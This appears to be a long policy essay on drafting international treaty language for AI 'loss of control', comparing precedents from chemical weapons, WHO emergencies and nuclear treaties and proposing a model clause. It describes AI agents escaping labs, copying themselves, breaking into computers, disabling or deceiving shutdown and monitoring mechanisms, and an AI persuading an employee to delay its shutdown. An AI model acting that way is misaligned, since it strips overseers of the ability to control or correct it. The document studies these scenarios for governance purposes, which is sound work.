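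The Bosnian judgment of 2007 also held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But the Court can hold the state responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. A duty to "prevent loss of control" might work the same way.

An intent requirement in an AI treaty would suit some dangers much better than others. Somebody who builds a secret loyalty into an army's software does it on purpose, and may leave records. But an AI system could escape without any human intending it, and proving what the system itself "intended" would be a strange task for a court.

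States can also opt out of Article IX. In 2025, the Court removed Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates from its list because the Emirates had opted out. The United States and China both have reservations to the same article, which suggests they would also opt out of a similar clause in an AI treaty.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define a "public health emergency of international concern" in general terms, as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. That definition would be hard for a local health official to apply, so an annex provides a decision instrument that breaks the first decision into easier questions.

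Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. For other events, the official asks:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require notification. This covers 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers, so the instrument is weighted towards reporting. The state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO may also use reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them, so a state gains less by staying silent.

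Notification doesn't declare an emergency. The WHO's Director-General decides that after hearing a committee of experts, and can then issue temporary recommendations. By the end of 2024, Directors-General had declared eight emergencies, several of them amid disputes:

- **Ebola in West Africa, 2014.** The declaration came in August, when almost 1,000 people had died. Doctors Without Borders had called the outbreak out of control in June.
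- **Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2019.** The committee advised against a declaration three times, once after cases had reached Uganda. It worried that a declaration would lead to harmful restrictions on travel and trade, which critics said was not part of the definition.
- **COVID-19, 2020.** The committee was divided on 22 and 23 January. The declaration came a week later.
- **Mpox, 2022.** Nine committee members were against a declaration and six in favour. The Director-General declared an emergency anyway.

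The experts in these cases mostly had the same facts and definition, but they disagreed about how to weigh the facts and what a declaration would cause. A longer definition would probably not have changed that. The mpox case shows the value of giving one person the final decision. In the Security Council, a much smaller minority could have blocked the declaration.

Many governments took COVID-19 seriously only when the WHO called it a "pandemic" in March 2020, although the word then had no legal effect under the Regulations. Amendments adopted in 2024 and in force since September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must meet four conditions: wide geographical spread, health systems unable to cope, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid and fairly shared international action. A "high risk" of the first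 three is enough, so the Director-General can use the term before hospitals are full. The outcome-based definitions of loss of control would not allow such an early declaration.

The new tier adds little force, since the resulting recommendations still don't bind states. In early 2020, many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice. But governments can still object to a definition when its consequences aren't binding. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, partly on the ground that their terms were vague and broad.

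### North Korea and "extraordinary events"

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The words "it decides" leave that judgement to the withdrawing state, which does not need anyone else's agreement. It has to give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and say which events it has in mind.

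North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, citing American military exercises in South Korea and inspectors' demand to see two sites that they suspected held nuclear waste. The United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether these were extraordinary events. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

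In January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect at once, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice period ten years earlier. Other states disputed this, but the parties never formally settled whether and when North Korea had left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which begins with Article 39, and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The broad term in Article 39, "threat to the peace", allowed the Council to respond after the treaty's own wording had failed to keep North Korea in the treaty, but the sanctions did not bring it back.

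More precise wording might have made North Korea's excuses look worse, but it would hardly have stopped a government determined to leave. A withdrawal clause like this is also often needed to get states to join. The ABM Treaty contained almost the same words, and the United States used them to leave in 2002.

A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a government cite a rival's supposed breakthrough as an extraordinary event. Three months' notice would also be short, because a developer with chips and data already in place could start training a large model the day the notice expired and finish in a few months.

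### Words whose meaning grows

One clear advantage of general terms in court is that their meaning can grow. In 1858, Costa Rica and Nicaragua agreed that the San Juan River belonged to Nicaragua but that Costa Rica had a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". A century and a half later, Costa Rican companies were taking tourists along the river. Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade", which would have let boats carry goods but not tourists. Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce".

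The International Court of Justice agreed with Costa Rica in 2009. It then considered whether commerce included tourism, which almost nobody would have had in mind in 1858. It held that if parties use a generic term knowing that its meaning is likely to evolve, in a treaty with a very long or unlimited duration, an interpreter should presume that they meant the term to evolve. "Commerce" now includes carrying passengers for payment, so the treaty covers paid trips for tourists.

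The Court still limited what the word could cover. Costa Rican police boats on patrol were not engaged in commerce by any standard, so they had no right to use the river. Judge Skotnikov doubted the presumption but reached the same result on tourism because Nicaragua had tolerated the tourist boats for years, which counts as subsequent practice.

The meaning of "loss of control" could well evolve in this way, at least in a treaty without an end date. A court in 2045 could apply the term to systems that nobody imagined when the treaty was signed, much as the climate advisory opinion relied on later decisions to tighten an older text. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could not evolve in this way, because a number isn't a generic term.

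A vague term can also come to require less over time. Suppose a 2028 treaty requires "human control" over attacks, and by 2045 most armies let an officer approve 500 targets with one signature. A state could argue that people now ordinarily call this control. To prevent this, drafters could define a minimum, such as a separate human decision for each attack.

This method is also too slow for an emergency. Costa Rica's case about tourist boats, which it took to court in 2005 after years of argument, lasted almost four years before the judgment.

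### The US–China incident channel

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is supposed to work within hours. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification mechanism during talks in New York a few days before the Washington summit.

In mid-November the mechanism was not yet operational, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. At Shenzhen a few days later, they promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

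The governments have not settled which events the channel is for, and even the American descriptions vary. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the original proposal as covering AI incidents "that could threaten national security". The White House fact sheet, as The Korea Times quotes it, mentions only "SI incidents" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). In November, Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The table applies the three phrases to invented events.

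| Event | "SI incidents" | "Serious incidents" | "Could threaten national security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American chatbot gives thousands of Chinese customers wrong medical advice | Yes | Probably | No |
| An agent escapes from an American laboratory to rented servers in Singapore and does no damage | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| A Chinese power company finds an AI agent in its network and suspects the US military | Yes | Yes | Yes |
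| An American developer finds that its new model could break into most banks, and locks it away | Doubtful, since nothing has happened | Doubtful | Yes, if a discovery is an "incident" |

The September Call proposed convening states at capability thresholds for cases like the one in the last row. States might never learn of such a case through a channel for reporting incidents.

In the best-known criticism, the Tribune argues that without a threshold, nobody knows when to use the channel. By contrast, it says, the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like.

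The comparison is only partly right. The 1963 agreement set up a link for use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency. The two leaders first used it in earnest in 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. A hotline can therefore work without a definition of an emergency if both leaders want to talk.

A treaty can instead require states to call each other. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of three kinds of event if they could create a risk of nuclear war: an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems. These triggers still required judgement, but a duty officer could recognise them, and they gave each side grounds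 to complain if the other had kept quiet.

The US–China channel so far resembles the 1963 agreement more than the 1971 one. Neither government has publicly accepted a duty to report a particular kind of event, so neither could accuse the other of breaking one. That matters because governments have reasons not to report. A government that reports an escape admits that its company failed, and may reveal what the company's models can do.

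A simple calculation suggests how low a good threshold would be. Let *C* be the cost of an unnecessary call, *L* the loss from failing to make a necessary one, and *p* the probability that the call is necessary. An official should call when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a needless call causes one day of embarrassment and a missed one does 500 times as much harm, the official should call whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. But officials usually bear the embarrassment themselves and share the larger loss with everyone else, so they will tend to wait too long. A short list of events that require a call would take this choice away from them.

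The two sides may not be ready to write that list. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war. After his visit to China, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters.

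Even a perfect list of threats would not make a state answer when another state calls. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. When the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart, and China declined for reasons other than the wording of an agreement.

### Relying on a text that binds nobody

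Most of the AI texts that mention loss of control are declarations, which give a state no legal claim and no right to take countermeasures (normally illegal acts that are lawful in response to another state's breach).

The practical difference is smaller than it seems, because states may always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cancelling a visit, expelling diplomats or tightening their own export rules. These acts need no legal ground, so a state can cite a declaration as its public reason for them.

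The non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the most encouraging example. The Soviet government signed it mainly for its provisions on borders. Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to record violations of the Act's human rights provisions. Western governments raised such cases at the follow-up meetings, and the Soviet Union could not easily dismiss a text that it had published in its own newspapers. The political effect was slow, however, and the Soviet government arrested many of the group's members.

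The same process later produced a formal way to invoke a non-binding text. Under the Moscow Mechanism of 1991, a state that sees a "particularly serious threat" to the human rights commitments in another participating state can start an expert investigation without that state's consent if nine others support it. In March 2022, 45 states used the mechanism after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the experts published their report within six weeks. "Particularly serious" is as vague as any term in the AI texts, but the mechanism works because it requires a set number of supporters, not a court ruling on what the phrase means, and because an investigation is a fairly mild consequence.

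If a Paris Call signatory's model escaped and its shutdown mechanism failed, other signatories could criticise the company, but the Call has no procedure for responding. Domestic law might do more. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for deceptive public statements, although it would have to show that the company's promise was specific enough to mislead someone.

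The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is weaker still, since only the United States has described it. Bessent counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China could therefore embarrass the US government by quoting him after an American operation without human involvement, but the United States has no comparable Chinese statement to quote.

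### Broad terms as a pretext

A term broad enough to cover an unexpected danger also covers things that aren't dangerous. In 2018, the United States put tariffs on steel from Canada, the European Union and others, citing national security. World trade rules allow a state to take measures "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in a "war or other emergency in international relations". In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels found no such emergency. The United States rejected the rulings and maintained that only it could judge its own security. A government that mostly wanted to hold back a competitor's chip industry could similarly invoke a rule allowing sanctions against a state whose AI "threatens human control".

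Broad authority to use force can do more damage. In March 2011, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. The NATO campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China, which had abstained, said that NATO had gone far beyond the mandate, and Russia cited Libya when the two vetoed a resolution on Syria that October. NATO governments replied that they couldn't protect civilians while the regime kept attacking them. The dispute made it harder for the Council to use that wording again.

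A narrow definition can help expose this kind of abuse, but it doesn't prevent it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin claimed to be stopping a genocide in the east of the country. Ukraine could take the matter to the International Court of Justice within two days because genocide had a legal definition and a court that could hear disputes about it. In March, the Court said it had seen no evidence for the allegation and ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. In 2024, the Court ruled that the Genocide Convention did not give it jurisdiction over the invasion itself, only over whether Ukraine had committed genocide.

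No AI treaty could authorise force just by naming a danger. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission, and it overrides other treaties. A state that bombed a foreign data centre without the Council's permission would have to argue that a training run was an armed attack or about to become one, which is difficult under current law. Still, the strike would be easier to defend to the public if both countries had signed a treaty containing the phrase "imminent loss of control".

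The calculation about telephone calls gives a very different result for a strike. If a mistaken strike does a quarter as much harm as the disaster it is meant to prevent, striking makes sense only when the probability of disaster is above 20%, even if the strike is certain to work. Nobody can estimate the risk of disaster from a foreign training run precisely enough to apply that threshold, and the estimate would come from the attacker's own intelligence service.

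## How can one text combine general and precise wording?

Drafters can use the same treaty to set a low bar for a telephone call and a much higher one for drastic measures. One way to do this is layered drafting, in which a general clause states the duty and more precise provisions determine when steps such as an inspection or a meeting follow. The layers can differ in legal force and in how easily the parties can change them. Treaties on chemical weapons, environmental warfare and the ozone layer each use a different version of this method.

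### A general ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and amount suit that purpose. The text comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, though the last is disputed ([Do vague obligations change what states and companies do?]).

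The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, its schedules, which tell states what to declare and inspectors what to check. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have served as weapons or easily could, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 can include chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not it is on a list. Whether a chemical is a weapon and whether it is on a schedule are therefore separate questions:

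| Chemical and use | Chemical weapon? | On a schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at a waterworks | No | No |
| Chlorine in an artillery shell | Yes | No |
| Phosgene in a plastics factory | No | Yes, Schedule 3 |
| A little sarin in a laboratory that tests gas masks | No | Yes, Schedule 1 |

The separation isn't perfect. The Convention defines a riot control agent as a chemical "not listed in a Schedule", so adding a chemical to a schedule also stops police from using it for riot control.

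Because the lists don't define the ban, states could accept an easier procedure for changing them. To amend the Convention itself, a majority of all parties must vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. *Article XV Amendments* gives a quicker route for the schedules:

1. A state proposes a change, and the OPCW's Director-General evaluates it within 60 days.
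2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation stands if no state objects within another 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties.
4. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, including those that objected.

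Without objections, a change should take about 360 days at most.

### How the Novichok agents joined the list

In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with one of the Novichok nerve agents. The agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which had not changed since the Convention took effect in 1997 (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). In April, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change, but only a state could formally propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October.

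The three countries' proposal described two families of molecules instead of naming individual chemicals. By Kelle's count, it covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. A list can therefore be nearly as broad as a general term, and can include variants that nobody has made yet. Russia criticised the proposal for including some molecules that might not be very toxic, and proposed five narrower groups of its own. For the same two families, Russia's version covered seven molecules.

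The Council recommended the three-country proposal in January 2019. In February it voted to reject Russia's package, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, so both proposals went to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, which made a compromise possible, according to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*.

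On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus, in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as their effective date. That was 600 days after the first proposal, so the objections added about eight months.

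The conference could also have voted on the schedules. Two days later, it adopted a budget that Russia and China opposed by 106 votes to 19, more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Russia may have been more willing to compromise on the schedules because it could have lost a similar vote, though neither Kelle nor McLeish establishes this.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The chemical combined features of two of the newly listed groups but belonged to neither. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. Poisoning someone with the chemical was still illegal because the general ban did not depend on the list.

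### A scale for "widespread, long-lasting or severe"

During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to prolong the monsoon and flood supply routes. *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War* (Vöneky, 2020) explains that press reports about this helped bring about the Environmental Modification Convention of 1976. Its parties may not make hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes if the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

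The treaty doesn't define these words, but the committee that negotiated it adopted a separate understanding. The Federation of American Scientists, or FAS, gives the three scales:

- "Widespread" means "encompassing an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometers".
- "Long-lasting" means "lasting for a period of months, or approximately a season".
- "Severe" means that there is "serious or significant disruption or harm" to people's lives, to natural or economic resources, or to anything else of value.

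Meeting one of the three criteria is enough. Artificial rain that floods roads across 400 square kilometres counts as widespread even if the roads dry within two weeks. The first two criteria are measurable, but the definition of the third mostly replaces one general word with others.

The understanding has less legal weight than the treaty. According to ICRC (2026), it is "not part of" the Convention, and UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* places it in the negotiating record. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter could use it to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The understanding is harder to present as an agreement among all the parties, since the committee had 30 members and the treaty now has 78 parties. A state can strengthen it by declaring that it reads the words the same way, as one state did in a declaration in the United Nations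 Treaty Series.

The text also has to state which treaty a scale belongs to. A 1977 protocol on the laws of war prohibits methods that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. Under that protocol, damage must meet all three conditions, and the negotiators generally took "long-term" to mean decades. If an AI treaty borrowed a word like "severe" without its scale, lawyers could argue for either standard.

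The scales in the environmental treaty limit what it bans. A hostile flood that covers 20 square kilometres, lasts a week and does only minor damage is not banned, whereas the chemical treaty still bans a poison that is missing from its lists. Some states tried to clarify or remove the three conditions, in the original negotiations and at later review conferences, but could not get consensus.

### Tightening limits by vote

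Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can use an "adjustment" to lower the permitted production and consumption of a listed ozone-damaging substance without ratifying anything new. The text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, requires six months' notice of a proposal and every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, the parties can adopt the adjustment as a last resort by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

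Originally, that two-thirds also had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest consumers strong power to block proposals. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 (available from the UN Environment Programme, or UNEP) replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the others. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the first group and 21 from the second. Any 51 countries can therefore block it, as can any 20 of the 40 in the second group.

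The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that an adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the official notice. A state that loses the vote is bound too, because it consented to this rule when it joined. Parties have used the procedure often, and UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others.

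To control a new substance, however, the parties need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. They used both procedures at their 1997 meeting, according to a notice in the University of Oregon collection. Under an AI treaty with the same division, the parties could quickly lower a limit on training computation. But if developers began to get dangerous abilities from the computation used to run models, the parties would have to ratify an amendment before they could limit that computation.

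### Who gains power from updates

Each way of keeping a definition current moves power to somebody, and each leaves opponents a way to resist.

| Device | Who gains power | How others can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical annex | States with the expertise to propose and defend entries | Object, then gather enough votes at the conference |
| Scientific body | The experts and whoever appoints them | Withhold data or ignore the advice |
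| Scheduled review | States that want change, because the subject returns to the agenda | Insist on consensus or stay away |
| Default rule | Whoever prefers the result that follows when nobody agrees | Win the vote needed to override it |
| Agreed interpretation | States that take part in adopting it | Vote against it and deny that it binds them |

Scientific advisers need good information to be useful. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into Novichoks in 2011 and found nothing it could verify. After the Salisbury attack, it advised the OPCW to consider changing the schedules, but it couldn't start the procedure itself. A panel on AI would have a similar problem if developers kept their incident records secret, so it would need access to those records and the right to propose changes. Clear criteria in the treaty also help. Russia's proposal to add a disputed group of chemicals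 to the schedules failed largely because the OPCW's staff could compare the group with published criteria.

Scheduled reviews can stop. The first review conference of the environmental treaty, in 1984, was automatic, but later ones depended on requests or replies from the parties. The second took place in 1992. When the UN Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether the parties wanted a third, fewer than the required ten said yes, so the old wording stayed in place without anyone having to defend it. A fixed date for each review would prevent this, although it can't make the parties agree.

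Default rules matter most for numbers that lose their meaning over time, such as a limit on computation ([Can a treaty define the dangerous technology instead of the danger?]). Making the limit fall automatically would stop a state from loosening it simply by blocking changes, but an automatic rule can also go badly wrong. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that falls to a third each year is

10²⁵ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

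after ten years. One H100 chip at full speed would reach that in about two days. The treaty would therefore need a floor, or a rule that the automatic reductions end after, say, four years unless the parties renew them.

Agreed interpretations are the quickest method because they do not change the treaty's text or need ratification, but this also makes them the easiest to dispute. It is uncertain whether the 2021 decision on knockout gas binds the ten states that voted against it, whereas a change to the chemical schedules binds even the states that object. Adopting an interpretation with the treaty and writing it into the text avoids most of these disputes.

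### A model clause on loss of control

The following clause is the author's own illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

1. General duty: Each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent loss of control of AI systems that anyone develops or runs on its territory.
2. Definition: Loss of control means that the people running an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it, or do not know that they need to. The cause and the duration do not matter. Annex A does not limit this definition.
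3. Reportable events: A Party shall notify all other Parties within 72 hours after anyone working for a system's operator notices an event in Annex A.
4. Consultation: Any Party may call a meeting, to begin within 48 hours, if an event in Annex A lasts more than three days, reaches three or more outside organisations, or involves a copy still running 24 hours after the first attempt to stop it. The meeting may recommend measures but not order them.
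5. Updating: A scientific panel shall review Annex A and the numbers in paragraphs 3 and 4 every year. A change that it proposes binds all Parties after 90 days unless a third of them object. If they do, the Parties shall vote within 60 days, and the change takes effect unless a majority rejects it.

Annex A would begin with four events:

- (a) a system connects to an outside network without its operator's permission;
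- (b) a system enters a computer without the owner's permission, and no human chose that computer as the target;
- (c) a system copies itself, without permission, to a computer that its operator does not run;
- (d) a system disables or deceives its operator's monitoring or shutdown mechanism, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

The last sentence of paragraph 2 follows the chemical schedules, so an event isn't lawful just because the list omits it. The numbers in paragraph 4 work like the scales in the environmental treaty, but they limit only the right to call a meeting, so a two-hour loss of control can still violate the general duty.

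The updating procedure would be the hardest part to negotiate, because neither the United States nor China could veto a change. They might insist on separate majorities, as in the Montreal Protocol, with states that have large data centres as one group. Six members of a group of ten would have to agree to a change, but in a group of only two, both would have to agree, so each could veto it.

### The clause applied to real incidents

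The table uses the same assumptions about the Medicare and Anthropic cases as the earlier comparison of definitions ([What would count as loss of control?]). It adds a case in which a chatbot offers a discount against its instructions.

| Case | Event in Annex A? | Could a Party call a meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes: (a) from 26 May, (b) from 11 July | Yes, because the intrusion lasted more than three days |
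| Medicare portal | (b), if no human chose the portal | Only if the access lasted more than three days |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | (b), since people chose only a practice target | Unclear: three organisations, but perhaps in separate events |
| Discount chatbot | No | No |

In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team noticed the disallowed internet access in late May. The United States would have had to notify the other parties by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the breach. Paragraph 3 counts the deadline from when anyone working for the operator notices an event, because the OpenAI leaders who handled a later incident did not know how significant the early signs were. A government could meet the deadline only if its own law required companies to report to it sooner.

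Notification might not have prevented the breach. If 20 developers each had two such events a week, governments would receive about 2,000 notices a year, and the one from OpenAI might not have stood out. But an office could keep up by reading eight notices each working day, and it might see that one developer's agents kept reaching the internet.

The clause also leaves open whether the United States would have broken the treaty. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know that it needed to, so the case meets the definition of loss of control. But Annex A can't establish whether the government had taken "all reasonable measures". The advantage of leaving this open is that governments could exchange information and meet before settling who was at fault.

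The Anthropic tests expose a drafting mistake in paragraph 4, which counts organisations per event although nothing in the clause defines one event. A state would count the three breaches separately if it wanted to avoid a meeting, or as one event with a common cause if it wanted to hold one. The drafters could add that breaches with the same cause count as one event.

The clause handles open-weight models badly. For example, a company in state A could publish a model, an anonymous user in state C could turn it into an agent, and the agent could spread through small businesses in state B. If the user tells nobody, C won't know about the agent and won't send a notice. A can say that nobody is running the agent on its territory. B may call a meeting once three businesses are affected, but no government at that meeting will have the agent's logs or any way to shut it down.

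A better version would let B send the notice and require A to make the original developer help find the copies. Neither change would stop the agent quickly, and developers of open-weight models could object that the second makes them responsible for what strangers do.

### Which layers suit concentration of power

A general duty could extend to concentration of power fairly easily. The Council of Europe's convention already has a similar duty on democratic institutions. A list of reportable events could also work if it covered conduct that somebody can document. Examples are an audit that finds a secret loyalty in military software, an order that puts all automated police units under one person's command, or the removal of parliament's access to a security system.

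The reporting duty would need a different form for cases where a president takes command of automated police. When an agent escapes from a company, the company's government may be embarrassed but usually wants the agent stopped. In the president's case, the government that must send the notice benefits from not sending it, so courts, auditors or parliamentary overseers would need the right to report directly to the treaty body and protection from dismissal.

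A measurable trigger for a meeting is even harder to define when the threat is one person gaining too much power. The hours since an AI escaped and the number of copies it has made are reasonable signs that the escape is getting worse, but no comparable number shows that a president is becoming too powerful. Countries could instead agree to meet after a specific act, such as the postponement of a national election while one person commands automated forces, but this trigger would miss a gradual takeover through lawful steps.

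The treaty would probably also have to drop the quick updating procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its quick procedure only for "matters of an administrative or technical nature". A new entry on how a country may command its police would not qualify, and few governments would let a scientific panel write it. Changes to this annex would need ratification, except perhaps for technical entries such as the methods auditors use to look for secret loyalties.

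### Does the annex become the real limit?

Critics of layered drafting can argue that officials and companies will follow the annex and forget the general duty. Customs officers and licensing offices work from lists, and Kelle points out that it is impractical for non-chemists to decide even whether a molecule belongs to a listed family. AI companies would have the same incentive to build their compliance systems around Annex A, because the events it lists trigger a 72-hour deadline. The study of the Paris Principles gives this worry some support, since governments adopted the firmly worded features and neglected the others.

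Even examples that drafters offer only as illustrations can narrow a treaty's reach in practice. Another understanding attached to the environmental treaty lists phenomena that such techniques might cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in the weather. The list is expressly not exhaustive, but Vöneky suggests that some states regard the treaty's subject as science fiction, which may be one reason relatively few have joined.

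The Chemical Weapons Convention's general clause covers even chemicals that its schedules don't list. After the Salisbury attack, Russia called the accusation against it "unfounded", but it could not have defended the attack by pointing out that the chemical was unlisted. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the Convention's clarification procedure to question Russia about Navalny's poisoning, although the chemical involved was still not on any schedule.

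This reply is right about the law but covers enforcement less fully. Russia answered with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address the questions. The other states repeated their request, but when Kelle wrote in 2022 they had not asked for a challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest tool. Inspectors routinely check listed chemicals but look for an unlisted one only after someone makes an accusation. Kelle therefore recommends that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general ban, which suggests that not everyone keeps it in mind.

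The model clause would also combine a precise list of events with a general duty. If an AI system, without deceiving anyone, persuaded an employee to postpone its shutdown for a week, no event in Annex A would have occurred and no government would have to send a notice. But a state that knew its developers' systems were doing this and did nothing would struggle to argue that it had taken all reasonable measures.
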